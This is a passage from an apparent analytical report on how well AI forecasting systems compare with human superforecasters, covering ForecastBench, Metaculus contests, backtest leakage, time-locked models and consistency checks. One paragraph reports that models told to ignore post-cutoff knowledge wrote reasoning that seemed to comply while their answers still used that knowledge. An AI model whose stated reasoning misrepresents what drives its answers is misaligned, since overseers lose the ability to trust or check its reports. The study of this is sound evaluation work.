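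Each side's score is its margin over the market, so comparing the superforecasters' 2024 score with Cassi's 2026 score also assumes that markets were equally hard to beat in both years. If AI traders have made prices more accurate since 2024, Cassi needed more skill than the superforecasters to get the same margin, and if prices have become less accurate, it needed less.

Forecasters tend to gain more on the market when it is uncertain, so the mix of questions can also affect their margin. Dominus tested whether the superforecasters had received a favourable mix. Correcting for the mix changed their margin only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

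Comparing the published index across dates can be misleading. The superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts never changed. The newer questions were harder for the market, which raised *C* and lowered everyone's index. The same *C* applies to Cassi, so the rise in *C* can't explain why Cassi moved ahead.

Another concern is that developers enter many AI systems, so sooner or later one would pass the human mark by chance, as a superforecaster noted in a survey discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. This seriously weakens the claim about Cassi, whose lead is small and which the institute singled out after seeing the scores. It matters less for dataset questions, where many systems are ahead, although systems built on similar models can get lucky together.

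Good Judgment also objects to the choice of questions. The institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The company says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, for which data are scarce. Adjusting for difficulty cannot answer this objection, because the objection is about the kinds of questions the test leaves out.

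The institute plans to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026. That would again test people and current AI systems on the same questions, although the results of a single round would also become outdated. The human forecasts may also be more accurate than before, because many skilled forecasters now use AI for research. The comparison would then be between AI alone and people using AI.

### Are the systems copying the market?

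Good Judgment says nobody has established whether the leading systems forecast independently or repackage market prices. It cites the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model had been shown.

Dominus tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, against the market. Hundreds of tests will produce some apparent winners by luck. After correcting for this, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without the correction, two forecasters beat the market, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017), where p is the probability of a result at least this good if the forecaster had no real advantage.

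Dominus argues that it is fair to test the superforecasters and Cassi separately because other people had already singled them out. This argument works well for the superforecasters, whom the organisers chose as the human standard in 2024, before anyone had a score. It is weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it was already doing well on the same leaderboard, so Cassi's p-value of 0.004 overstates the evidence.

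The test is stricter than Dominus's summary suggests. According to the summary, no entry demonstrably beats the price it was shown, but the calculation uses the price on the day of the deadline, which is ten days newer than the one shown. Across 3,175 questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. If that gap also holds for the questions Cassi and the superforecasters answered, Cassi beat the price it was shown by about 0.030 and the superforecasters by about 0.025. The organisers have good reason to use the newer price, because a system with internet access can look it up.

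The analysis barely changes the comparison between AI and people, because the superforecasters saw the market prices too. One wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. If Cassi's margin is real, copying alone can't explain it, since a forecaster that only copied the newest price would have a margin of zero.

Simpler systems, though, get most of their accuracy on market questions from the market price. The institute runs its own basic models with and without the price. Their typical market index is 51.5 without it, barely better than guessing, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged. Most public questions have no market, so a high score from a system that has seen the crowd's answer is weak evidence of how well it would do on them.

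Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. An AI system did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. For example, they gave the September 2025 cut a 100% chance, while the market's probability was in the low 90s. But the test covers few decisions, because it began in November 2024 and the Federal Reserve sets rates about eight times a year. Moving from 92% to 100% on an event that happens improves the Brier score by only 0.0064.

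### Live contests on Metaculus

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids relying on an old baseline by having people and AI systems, which it calls bots, answer the same questions in the same season. Its ten professional forecasters, or Pros, have excellent records on the site. They have three days for each question and can discuss it, and the bots can't see their forecasts. Metaculus chooses the ten bots for the opposing team by their scores on other questions, so a bot can't make the team just by being lucky on the questions used to compare the two teams.

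On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero means equal performance. If the Pros gave that outcome 70%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
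| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

When Good Judgment defended human forecasters in July 2026, it quoted Metaculus as reporting that the Pros had won every season "by a large margin". The spring result doesn't fit that description. The score of −1.25 is equivalent to the bots giving 69% to an outcome to which the Pros gave 70%, with an interval from about 67% to 72%. The spring comparison used 99 questions, too few to show which team is better, but it makes a human lead as large as the one in 2025 very unlikely.

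Nine of the ten Pros individually scored higher than every bot on the shared questions, although many of the differences could have been due to luck. The Pro team did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins when they won.

These contests are part of FutureEval, which Metaculus (2026) launched in February as a continuing benchmark. It also includes the human baselines and a leaderboard of standard AI models that all answer questions using the same simple prompt. At the launch, Metaculus projected that such models might pass its community's combined forecast by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027. In May they were still slightly below the community, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

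The tournament bots do better than these standard models because their developers add scaffolding, software that guides a model through steps such as searching for news, splitting up a question and combining several forecasts. The best bot that used only the simple prompt came 18th of 173 in spring.

### What a tournament win shows

In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup is a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants and about fifty questions. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, told the Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot a 15% chance of winning that season.

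The win shows that a cheap system can finish ahead of several hundred people on questions that resolve within about four months, but not that it is better than the best people, who may not have entered. The scoring also rewards whoever is closest to the truth for longest, which favours software that can check the news around the clock.

Luck strongly affects the results of a fifty-question contest. Partway through the summer cup, only two people and two AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and another AI system from the spring top ten had fallen to 40th. Three AI systems in the top five are stronger evidence than the win itself, because one lucky entry can't explain all three. Telling the Future (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, says that AI is now close to human performance but compares these tournament results to exhibition matches.

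One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the betting market Kalshi. This is evidence that the AI can find mispriced bets, but a trader can choose which questions to bet on. A minister needs an answer to a particular question, even if the AI has no advantage on it.

### Level with people or better than them

An AI that matched superforecasters would already be useful, because it can answer in minutes for a few dollars, while a human team may charge more than $10,000 and take a week. But matching them would not show superhuman judgement, and there are reasons to doubt that AI scores will keep rising far beyond the human level.

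The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human teams on geopolitical events such as elections. They think most of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves, which no forecaster could remove. If an event truly has a 60% chance of happening, even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.24.

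Alexander disagrees with much of their thinking but says he has found no decisive refutation of this prediction. In July he judged the best bots and the best people too close to separate, and guessed that bots were slightly better in finance and people slightly better elsewhere. Later, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, he writes that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. The gap between ordinary forecasters and superforecasters shows that skill once had plenty of room to improve, but only further gains on new questions could show how much room is left above the superforecasters.

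### Politics and business

Most tournament questions are not very politically contentious, but those in Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) are. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, publishes probabilities from three AI companies, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, next to forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community. Readers can see the AI systems' reasoning, and the questions stay on the page after they resolve, so poor forecasts remain visible. An AI's record needs to include politically contentious questions if partisans are to accept it.

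Such a record will take a long time to show which forecasters are better. The experts answered only six of the main questions. The forecasts also have different dates: Mantic's system answered on 16 June, the expert survey closed on 27 July, and the Metaculus figures are from 11 August. Those who answered later had seen more news, so a better score might reflect better information. Bright Line Watch also adjusts the experts' probabilities for pessimism. A track record makes this kind of correction possible, and evaluators could apply it to the AI forecasts too once enough questions had resolved.

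In autumn 2025, Csaszar and colleagues tested business judgement using 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All had launched after every model in the study had finished training. Nineteen AI models read anonymous summaries of about 500 words and predicted, for every pair of projects, which would raise more. Managers recruited online did the same, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30. The researchers publicly registered the predictions before the outcomes were known.

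The measure of success was rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right and averages 0 for random guessing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74, the best investor 0.45, and the combined ranking of 346 managers 0.19. Gemini put 79% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 67% for the best investor and 56% for the managers.

These results suggest that good models can beat people with relevant experience when both have the same text, but they are much weaker evidence about the best human forecasters. None of the people were selected for a scored forecasting record, and each manager compared only three pairs. The gap between Gemini and the best investor had a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The 435 pairs all come from 30 projects, so they contain far less information than 435 independent predictions would. Gemini was also the best of 19 models,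 so some of its high score may be luck.

The study's results are also a reason not to trust AI as a category. Anthropic's Claude models ranked near the bottom of the AI group, although they were among the strongest on common benchmarks at the time. The smallest of three Gemma models from Google beat the largest. Someone who chose an AI advisor by general reputation might have received much worse forecasts than Gemini's.

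### A record belongs to one version

Each of these records is for a particular system with particular tools. Cassi's entry is a pipeline that breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model give the final answer. Changing any part may change the accuracy. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran GPT-5.1 twice with the same prompt and news source, changing only how much reasoning the model did. The version that reasoned more scored 11.3 against the other Metaculus-run bots, compared with 4.6 for the version that reasoned less.

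Leading models also change faster than evaluators can test them. Epoch AI (2026) counted 17 changes of the leading model between February 2024 and June 2026, and models stayed in the lead for a median of about seven weeks. A new system has to wait 50 days before it appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard, and by then a typical leading model is about to lose its place.

Cassi's entry, which has the date 10 May 2026 in its name, first passed the superforecasters on market questions 50 days later, on 29 June. Only questions that resolve quickly can be scored in that time. A three-year forecast from the first round in 2024 can't receive a final score until 2027, when few people will want advice from the model that made it.

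Metaculus scored 297 questions in a season of 14 weeks. At that rate it would take about a year to collect the 1,130 questions in the earlier example, even if they were all independent. Developers may also change their bots during a season, so a single score can cover several versions of a bot.

Newer models have become better forecasters on average, but we can't assume that each update is an improvement, so a predecessor's record isn't enough reason to trust a new version. In the spring comparison, GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 with the higher reasoning setting, while the older GPT-5.1 scored 11.3. The intervals overlap, so the older model may not really be better.

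A government could keep using the tested version while a newer one builds up a record on the same questions. The version in use would probably be out of date, but its error rate would be known. Using questions that resolve quickly would shorten the wait, since the preliminary leaderboard requires only 225 resolved dataset questions, which usually takes about ten days. Those results would measure how well the new version predicts next week's statistics, but they would be weak evidence of its judgement on a policy whose effects take years to appear. Backtesting on past events could test it on longer-range questions immediately, provided that it hasn't been exposed to the outcomes.

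## Conditional, causal, distant and unprecedented questions

AI forecasters have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on tournament questions, which mostly ask whether something will happen within a few months. But a minister deciding whether to pay for vaccines before the trials end needs to know what difference the money would make, sometimes over many years, and the situation may have no close precedent.

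### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as the probability that a government will have vaccine doses by spring if it spends heavily on them. A causal forecast estimates how much the spending itself would change that probability. The two can differ widely, because countries that spend more may also have other advantages that bring doses sooner.

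Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all countries have a strong vaccine industry. Of these, 80% spend heavily, compared with 20% of the others. The chances of having doses by spring are:

| | Heavy spending | Little spending |
|---|---|---|
| Strong industry | 70% | 60% |
| Weak industry | 30% | 20% |

In both kinds of country, the money raises the chance by ten percentage points. But 80% of heavy spenders have a strong industry, so the correct conditional forecast for a heavy spender is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. For a country that spends little, it is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%. A minister who mistook this 34-point gap for the effect of the money would overestimate that effect more than threefold.

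The causal calculation uses the same mix of countries in both cases. Writing *k* for the kind of country, the chance of early doses if every country spent heavily is

$$\sum_k P(\text{doses} \mid \text{heavy spending}, k)\; P(k)$$

This gives 50%, and the same sum for little spending gives 40%. The conditional forecast replaces *P*(*k*) with the mix among countries that chose to spend heavily. An advisor that answered 62% for heavy spending and 28% for little spending would be perfectly calibrated, so a good Brier score on conditional questions doesn't show that an advisor understands causes.

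Conditional forecasts also take longer to score, because evaluators have to discard every question whose condition doesn't come true. If conditions come true a fifth of the time, evaluators need to ask 5,650 questions to get the 1,130 scored ones in the earlier example.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully grasp the idea of a condition. The specialists Scott Alexander consulted expect gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such questions, but wouldn't guess whether it was better than the average smart person. The institute is working on a benchmark that should give a better measure. The startup Cassi is more confident. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* describes Cassi's system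 as the top-ranked AI on Metaculus's leaderboard. It also reports that the company says it already sells conditional forecasts to institutions, which is evidence of demand but not of accuracy.

An AI could build a causal forecast from many conditional ones. It would forecast the outcome for every combination of the factors that might matter, then compare cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but feasible for an AI. Astral Codex Ten mentions at least one company that tries something similar, but cites no study of how well it works.

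The difficulty is choosing which factors to include. Leaving out the strength of the vaccine industry would bring back the error in the example. Including the number of factories at the end of the programme would cause the opposite error, because building factories is one way money brings doses sooner. An advisor therefore needs some causal understanding before it can use the method.

### Replaying a strategy game

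Nobody can observe the same country with and without a spending policy, so we can never check a causal forecast against real events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on the Civilization series. A forecaster receives a report on a game's current state and answers questions about later states. The benchmark then continues the game and scores the answers. For causal questions, it uses pairs of game worlds that differ by one intervention.

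A tester could load a saved game, give one player extra gold, and play on from there. Because chance affects each run, the tester would have to replay the game many times both with and without the gold. If the true chances of some outcome were 50% with the gold and 40% without it, detecting the difference would take about 385 replays of each version, by the same statistical standards as in the earlier example. A computer can run these replays, which would be impossible for a real event such as a pandemic. The game can also supply rare events and questions with any time horizon.

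Freeciv is much simpler than a real economy, and its rules are public, so an AI may have learned them in training. Alexander's case for the method still depends only on accuracy falling by a similar amount in the game and in the world as questions go from ordinary to conditional to causal, which he offers as a reasonable starting assumption. If an AI confused correlation with cause even in Freeciv, a minister would have good reason to doubt its claims about vaccine spending. Success in the game would be weaker evidence for trusting those claims, since there is no rulebook for how a real economy responds to money.

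### How outcomes leak into backtests

Nobody can score a forecast about 2050 until 2050. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, points out that this delay deprives forecasters of practice. Skilled short-term forecasters may also have picked up habits that are wrong for long-range questions. Expecting change to be slower than it seems is a good rule for the coming months, but it might be a bad one for the coming decades.

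Backtesting avoids the wait for outcomes. Researchers choose a past date, restrict the AI to information from before it, and ask about events between that date and the present. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how knowledge of the outcomes can still reach the AI.

The choice of test questions can reveal the answers. Suppose that researchers in 2025 tested an AI on a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so in 2025 the researchers could score the question only if the answer was no. An AI that knows the year of the test can work this out. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, needed no forecasting for reasons of this kind.

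Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a similar flaw, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One set includes a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which hardly anyone would have asked in October. Even simple programs that sort questions by surface features correctly answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that set.

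Search engines also leak later information, both through revised web pages and through how they rank results. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became widely known only during the pandemic. If a search engine ranks old pages using current knowledge, an AI can infer from the results which details will turn out to matter.

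A model's knowledge may extend past the cutoff its developer states. GPT-4o had an official knowledge cutoff of October 2023. When asked about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year, it answered that there was no record of one. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a few months' gap after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release. *OracleProto* (2026) likewise treats stated cutoffs as a working rule and not a guarantee.

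*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) concludes that telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't work. The models wrote reasoning that appeared to respect the date, but their accuracy still reflected what they knew about later events. So researchers can't reliably check whether later knowledge has affected a backtest by reading the model's reasoning.

Even a small leak can decide a close comparison. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several claims that AI had matched top human forecasters, because the claims rest on backtests. In one of these, on 177 Metaculus questions, the AI's Brier score was 0.0934 and the human crowd's was 0.0952. The AI led only after the researchers statistically rescaled its probabilities; its score was 0.0999 before that. If leaks had turned just four average answers into perfect ones, they would account for the whole lead.

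Backtests are still useful for development. The Hindustan Times reports that forecasting startups rerun their bots on snapshots of past data to see how different instructions would have changed the predictions. But a bot version that searches more thoroughly may do better partly because it finds more leaked information about the outcomes.

### Models trained only on old text

A more thorough solution is a time-locked model, trained only on text from before a chosen date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one with 13 billion weights in *Introducing talkie*. They trained it from scratch on English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931, after using a program to filter out documents with phrases that didn't belong to the period.

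A model trained in this way can only continue a text, so the developers still have to teach it to answer questions. Ordinary training examples would bring in modern knowledge, so Levine and colleagues made examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they also used a current model, Anthropic's Claude, to grade talkie's answers, and as a result an earlier, smaller version of talkie wrote in the style of internet list articles.

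Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter with their own model, TypewriterLM. Its example answers could use only words from a historical source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the". Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, chose later dates and trained twelve models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on 3.1 billion words from before 1918 and also lists Ranke-4B, a family of models by Göttlich and colleagues.

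| Model | End of training text | Weights | Training text, in tokens (words or parts of words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion |
| Ranke-4B | various years, 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion |
| DatedGPT | each year, 2013 to 2024 | 1.3 billion | about 100 billion per model |

Researchers have so far asked the historical models for little that resembles policy advice. Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the New York Times and calculated how improbable each one was according to talkie. They measured this in bits per byte of text, where each additional bit halves the probability the model assigned to the text. The figure rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test with 2,344 events from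 1700 to 2025. Historical models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while the figures for a modern model stayed comparatively flat.

These tests are good evidence that the cutoffs mostly work, but they reveal little about foresight. A model may assign a description a low probability because the words are unfamiliar, even if the event was foreseeable. The results also don't yield a Brier score that researchers could compare with human forecasts.

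Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write programs in Python, a modern programming language, from a few examples. The models solved only very simple problems. In one success, talkie was given a program that encoded a message by shifting its letters, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

Finance researchers use models with more recent cutoffs to measure how much hindsight inflates backtest results. Yan and colleagues found a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points) in models whose training data covered the outcome period. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, treat a time-locked model's accuracy as a conservative lower bound, because it reflects only what the model can predict without leaked outcomes.

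Testing a model trained on old text against later events works only if its training data contains nothing written after the cutoff. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie names Franklin Roosevelt and lists New Deal laws. It also gives some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter the training data through misdated documents, or through later introductions and footnotes in old books. A correct forecast from talkie about the 1940s would therefore be poor evidence of foresight.

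The bigger limitation is that these models are weak. All their training text has to come from paper, and machine transcription makes many errors. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on standard machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Luo and colleagues report scores of 43.3% for TypewriterLM and 55.8% for talkie, compared with 77.4% for Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer weights than either.

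Part of the gap between talkie and a modern model of the same design arises because tests include questions about things nobody knew in 1930. When Levine and colleagues removed those questions, the gap shrank by roughly half. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the period from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the researchers compared the probabilities models gave to possible answers, but they couldn't compete with commercial models when they had to write their own answers.

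Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would still be far less capable than the AI a minister would consult today. If it failed to foresee the Cold War, the evidence available in 1930 might have contained no useful clues, or the model might have been too weak to use the clues that were there. Models with recent cutoffs learn from much more text, but researchers can test them only on events in the few years since.

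### History ran only once

History happened only once and its big events are connected, so training a model on one outcome reveals others. More text wouldn't remove this problem, which Shulman illustrates with the 2008 recession in his 80,000 Hours interview. In his longer-range example, developers take a model with no knowledge of the twentieth century and reward it for predicting quantum mechanics. The training would also shift the model's answers about nuclear weapons, which depend on the same physics. A correct forecast of nuclear weapons would then no longer show that the model could have foreseen them without that training.

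Paleka and colleagues give a smaller example. A model that learns in training who won an election has also learned something about who won the primaries before it. Developers can prevent this by training on questions in date order, but the model then gets no proper practice at predicting further ahead.

The connections between questions also weaken any test. If 1,000 questions about the twentieth century had an average correlation of 0.1, the formula for clustered questions would make them worth about ten independent ones. A test with so few independent questions can reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 that considers the next American presidential election a coin toss. If it picks a winner and answers every question about politics in 2025 as if that candidate had won, it has a 50% chance of an excellent score, and so a much better chance of topping a ranking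 than if it gave honest probabilities.

Shulman's remedy of training on plentiful independent cases applies here too. His long-range example is the romantic lives of 100 million people. Developers could then check whether the same methods of reasoning, applied to the data available in 1900, would have anticipated quantum mechanics or modern AI. This check would be valuable but would rest on only a few independent cases.

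### Underestimating AI progress

Past cases can mislead when a situation is new. Shulman says that in 2020 many people relied too heavily on how slow earlier vaccine trials had been, and didn't allow enough for governments' greater willingness to move quickly or for the differences between mRNA vaccines and older types.

Even forecasters with excellent records have underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. On 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, both groups did much better than educated members of the public but underestimated AI progress. Astral Codex Ten says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. Its latest example is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical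 problems with million-dollar prizes, that year.

Some specialists think dozens of wrong forecasts about AI progress may amount to a single piece of bad luck. Events with a 5% chance should happen 5% of the time, and because AI's abilities tend to improve together, one unlikely outcome could make many forecasts wrong at once. On this view, forecasters should expect their errors to even out later.

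Others think the usual method fails for AI. Good forecasters normally start with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and adjust it slightly for what is special about the present. For AI, people who reasoned from a big idea, scaling laws, may have done better. Scaling laws describe how models improve regularly as developers use more data and computing power. Sempere's point about habits learned on short-term questions would help explain why good forecasters were slow to switch. But a general habit of expecting slow change can't be the full explanation, because the forecasters in the institute's tournament overestimated improvements in climate technology.

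Bad luck becomes a less convincing explanation with each year of errors in the same direction. Forecasters who had fully learned from last year's surprise should be about as likely to guess too high as too low this year. If the years were independent, four underestimates in a row would then have a 1 in 16 chance. That is some evidence against bad luck, but four years are too few to settle the question, and the years may not be independent.

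Telling an AI forecaster to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't solve the problem, according to the specialists Alexander spoke to, because the AI just raises all its estimates about AI without working out what fast progress would imply. Whether a policy would be good if superhuman AI arrived by 2030 is a conditional question, and AI systems may also handle those badly.

### Predicting scientific advances

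Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, studied whether models that reason well about science can also predict it. Their test, called CUSP, covers 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The researchers took the advances in natural science from the journals *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and those in AI from lists of prominent papers and from benchmark results. They turned them into 17,429 questions of four types and tested six models. The results for advances after each model's knowledge cutoff were:

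| Task | Result of random guessing | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a given advance will happen by a given date | 50% correct | 45% to 53% correct |
| Pick the approach that will achieve it from a list | 25% correct | 43% to 79% correct |
| Propose an approach | not applicable | 3.3 to 5.0 points out of 10 |
| Predict when it will become public | not applicable | median error of 4 to 26 months, always too late |

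GPT-5.4 was the best at picking the approach, at 79%, but its yes-or-no forecasts were no better than coin tosses. All six models were overconfident on the yes-or-no questions.

The yes-or-no questions may not measure foresight very well. GPT-5.4 answered 49.1% correctly for advances after its training cutoff and 50.3% for advances before it, so it did hardly any better on research it could have read about in training. Many of the questions depend on fine details. One asks whether a method will show that a certain type of drug strengthens the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without increasing their effects on breathing and the heart. The false version changes part of this claim. A model may have a good sense of where a field is heading and still fail to tell the true version from the false one.

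The test's design may also partly explain the late dates. The set contains only advances that had happened by March 2026. If ten projects each looked likely to succeed in 2027 and one succeeded early, only the early one would be in the set, so even an ideal forecaster's dates would tend to be too late. A separate set of questions about the future avoided this problem. In one, models had to predict when the top score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI systems that operate computers, would rise from 79.6% to 83%. This happened in May 2026, and every model predicted a later date. That fits the pattern of underestimating AI progress, but it is a single question.

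In a comparison on 100 advances in AI, people answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, against 52.5% for GPT-4o with the same background material. This suggests that the questions can be answered with some success. However, many of the advances had already happened when the people answered. They were told to skip any they recognised, but half-remembered knowledge may still have helped them. GPT-4o was also much weaker than GPT-5.4 at picking approaches, so the comparison doesn't show how people would do against newer models.

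The models' proposals show the risk of judging an advisor by its explanations. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the proposals' average score for specificity rose from 2.9 to 6.2 out of 10, but their score for matching the approach that actually succeeded rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. A poor match doesn't prove that a proposal was wrong, since it can differ from the published method and still be workable.

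## Tests that need no answer key: consistency, political slant and flattery

Tournaments and backtests compare a model's answers with known outcomes, but many public questions never produce one. Researchers can still compare the model's answers with one another. They can check whether its probabilities are consistent, whether it gives one party's supporters better help than the other's, and whether its answer changes when the asker states an opinion.

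### Bets that lose whatever happens

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a new tax will raise at least 5 billion dollars in its first year. In a separate conversation, it gives a 50% chance that the tax will raise less. Exactly one of these must happen, so the true probabilities add up to 100%. The model's add up to 110%, so we can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing anything about the tax.

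The error would lose the model money if it bet at the probabilities it gave. It would pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if the tax raises the money, and 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't.

| Outcome | First ticket | Second ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tax raises at least 5 billion | 1 − 0.60 = +0.40 | 0 − 0.50 = −0.50 | −0.10 |
| The tax raises less | 0 − 0.60 = −0.60 | 1 − 0.50 = +0.50 | −0.10 |

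The model pays 1.10 for tickets that together always pay 1. If its probabilities had added up to less than 100%, the other person could have profited by buying both tickets from it.

A set of bets that guarantees a loss is a Dutch book. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives the general formula for the bettor's payoff:

$$\sum_j s_j\,(\mathbf{1}_{H_j} - q_j)$$

Here *q* is the price of a ticket on the event *H*, and *s* is the number of tickets, which is negative if the bettor sells them. **1** equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A Dutch book exists if some choice of stakes makes the sum negative in every possible case. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities break the rules of probability. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) turn this result into a test in *Dutch Books for Language Models*.

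An inconsistent forecaster could also have scored better. Changing the probabilities that the tax will and won't raise the money from 60% and 50% to 55% and 45% improves the average Brier score by 0.0025, whichever happens. The gain is small, and the check doesn't show which probability was wrong or by how much. If the true chance that the tax raises the money is 10%, 55% is almost as bad an answer as 60%.

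### Inconsistent chess programs and forecasters

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) begins with chess, where programs already play far better than people. A person usually can't tell whether such a program has judged a position correctly. But if the board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board doesn't change who should win, so the program's evaluation shouldn't change either.

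The researchers tried this on 200,000 positions with the program Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The rating changed by more than 0.5 in about 180 of them (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, playing Leela's own recommended move cut its estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to zero. An algorithm that searched for bad cases found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. A random sample of questions could likewise miss most of an advisor's rare, severe errors.

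They then gave 380 forecasting questions, in several versions, to two OpenAI models of the time. The table shows how often the answers strongly violated each rule:

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Totals and records move only in the possible direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
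| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row makes the difference between the rules look larger than it is. A violation of the first rule counts as strong only if the sum is off by more than 20 percentage points, but under the formula for Bayes' rule a gap of four points between two products is enough.

Passing one check was also poor evidence of passing the others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, violations of the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

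The method also works when people disagree about how to judge a decision. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases the model refused bail but would have granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. Critics and defenders of the bail system can agree that this is a mistake.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

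Consistency would be much more useful if it also showed which forecasters are accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests whether it does, using ten checks, one of which covers conditional probabilities. If a model gives a 60% chance that a regulator will approve a vaccine this year, and a 50% chance of mass vaccination by spring if the vaccine is approved, then to be consistent it must give a 30% chance that both will happen. The paper measures each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

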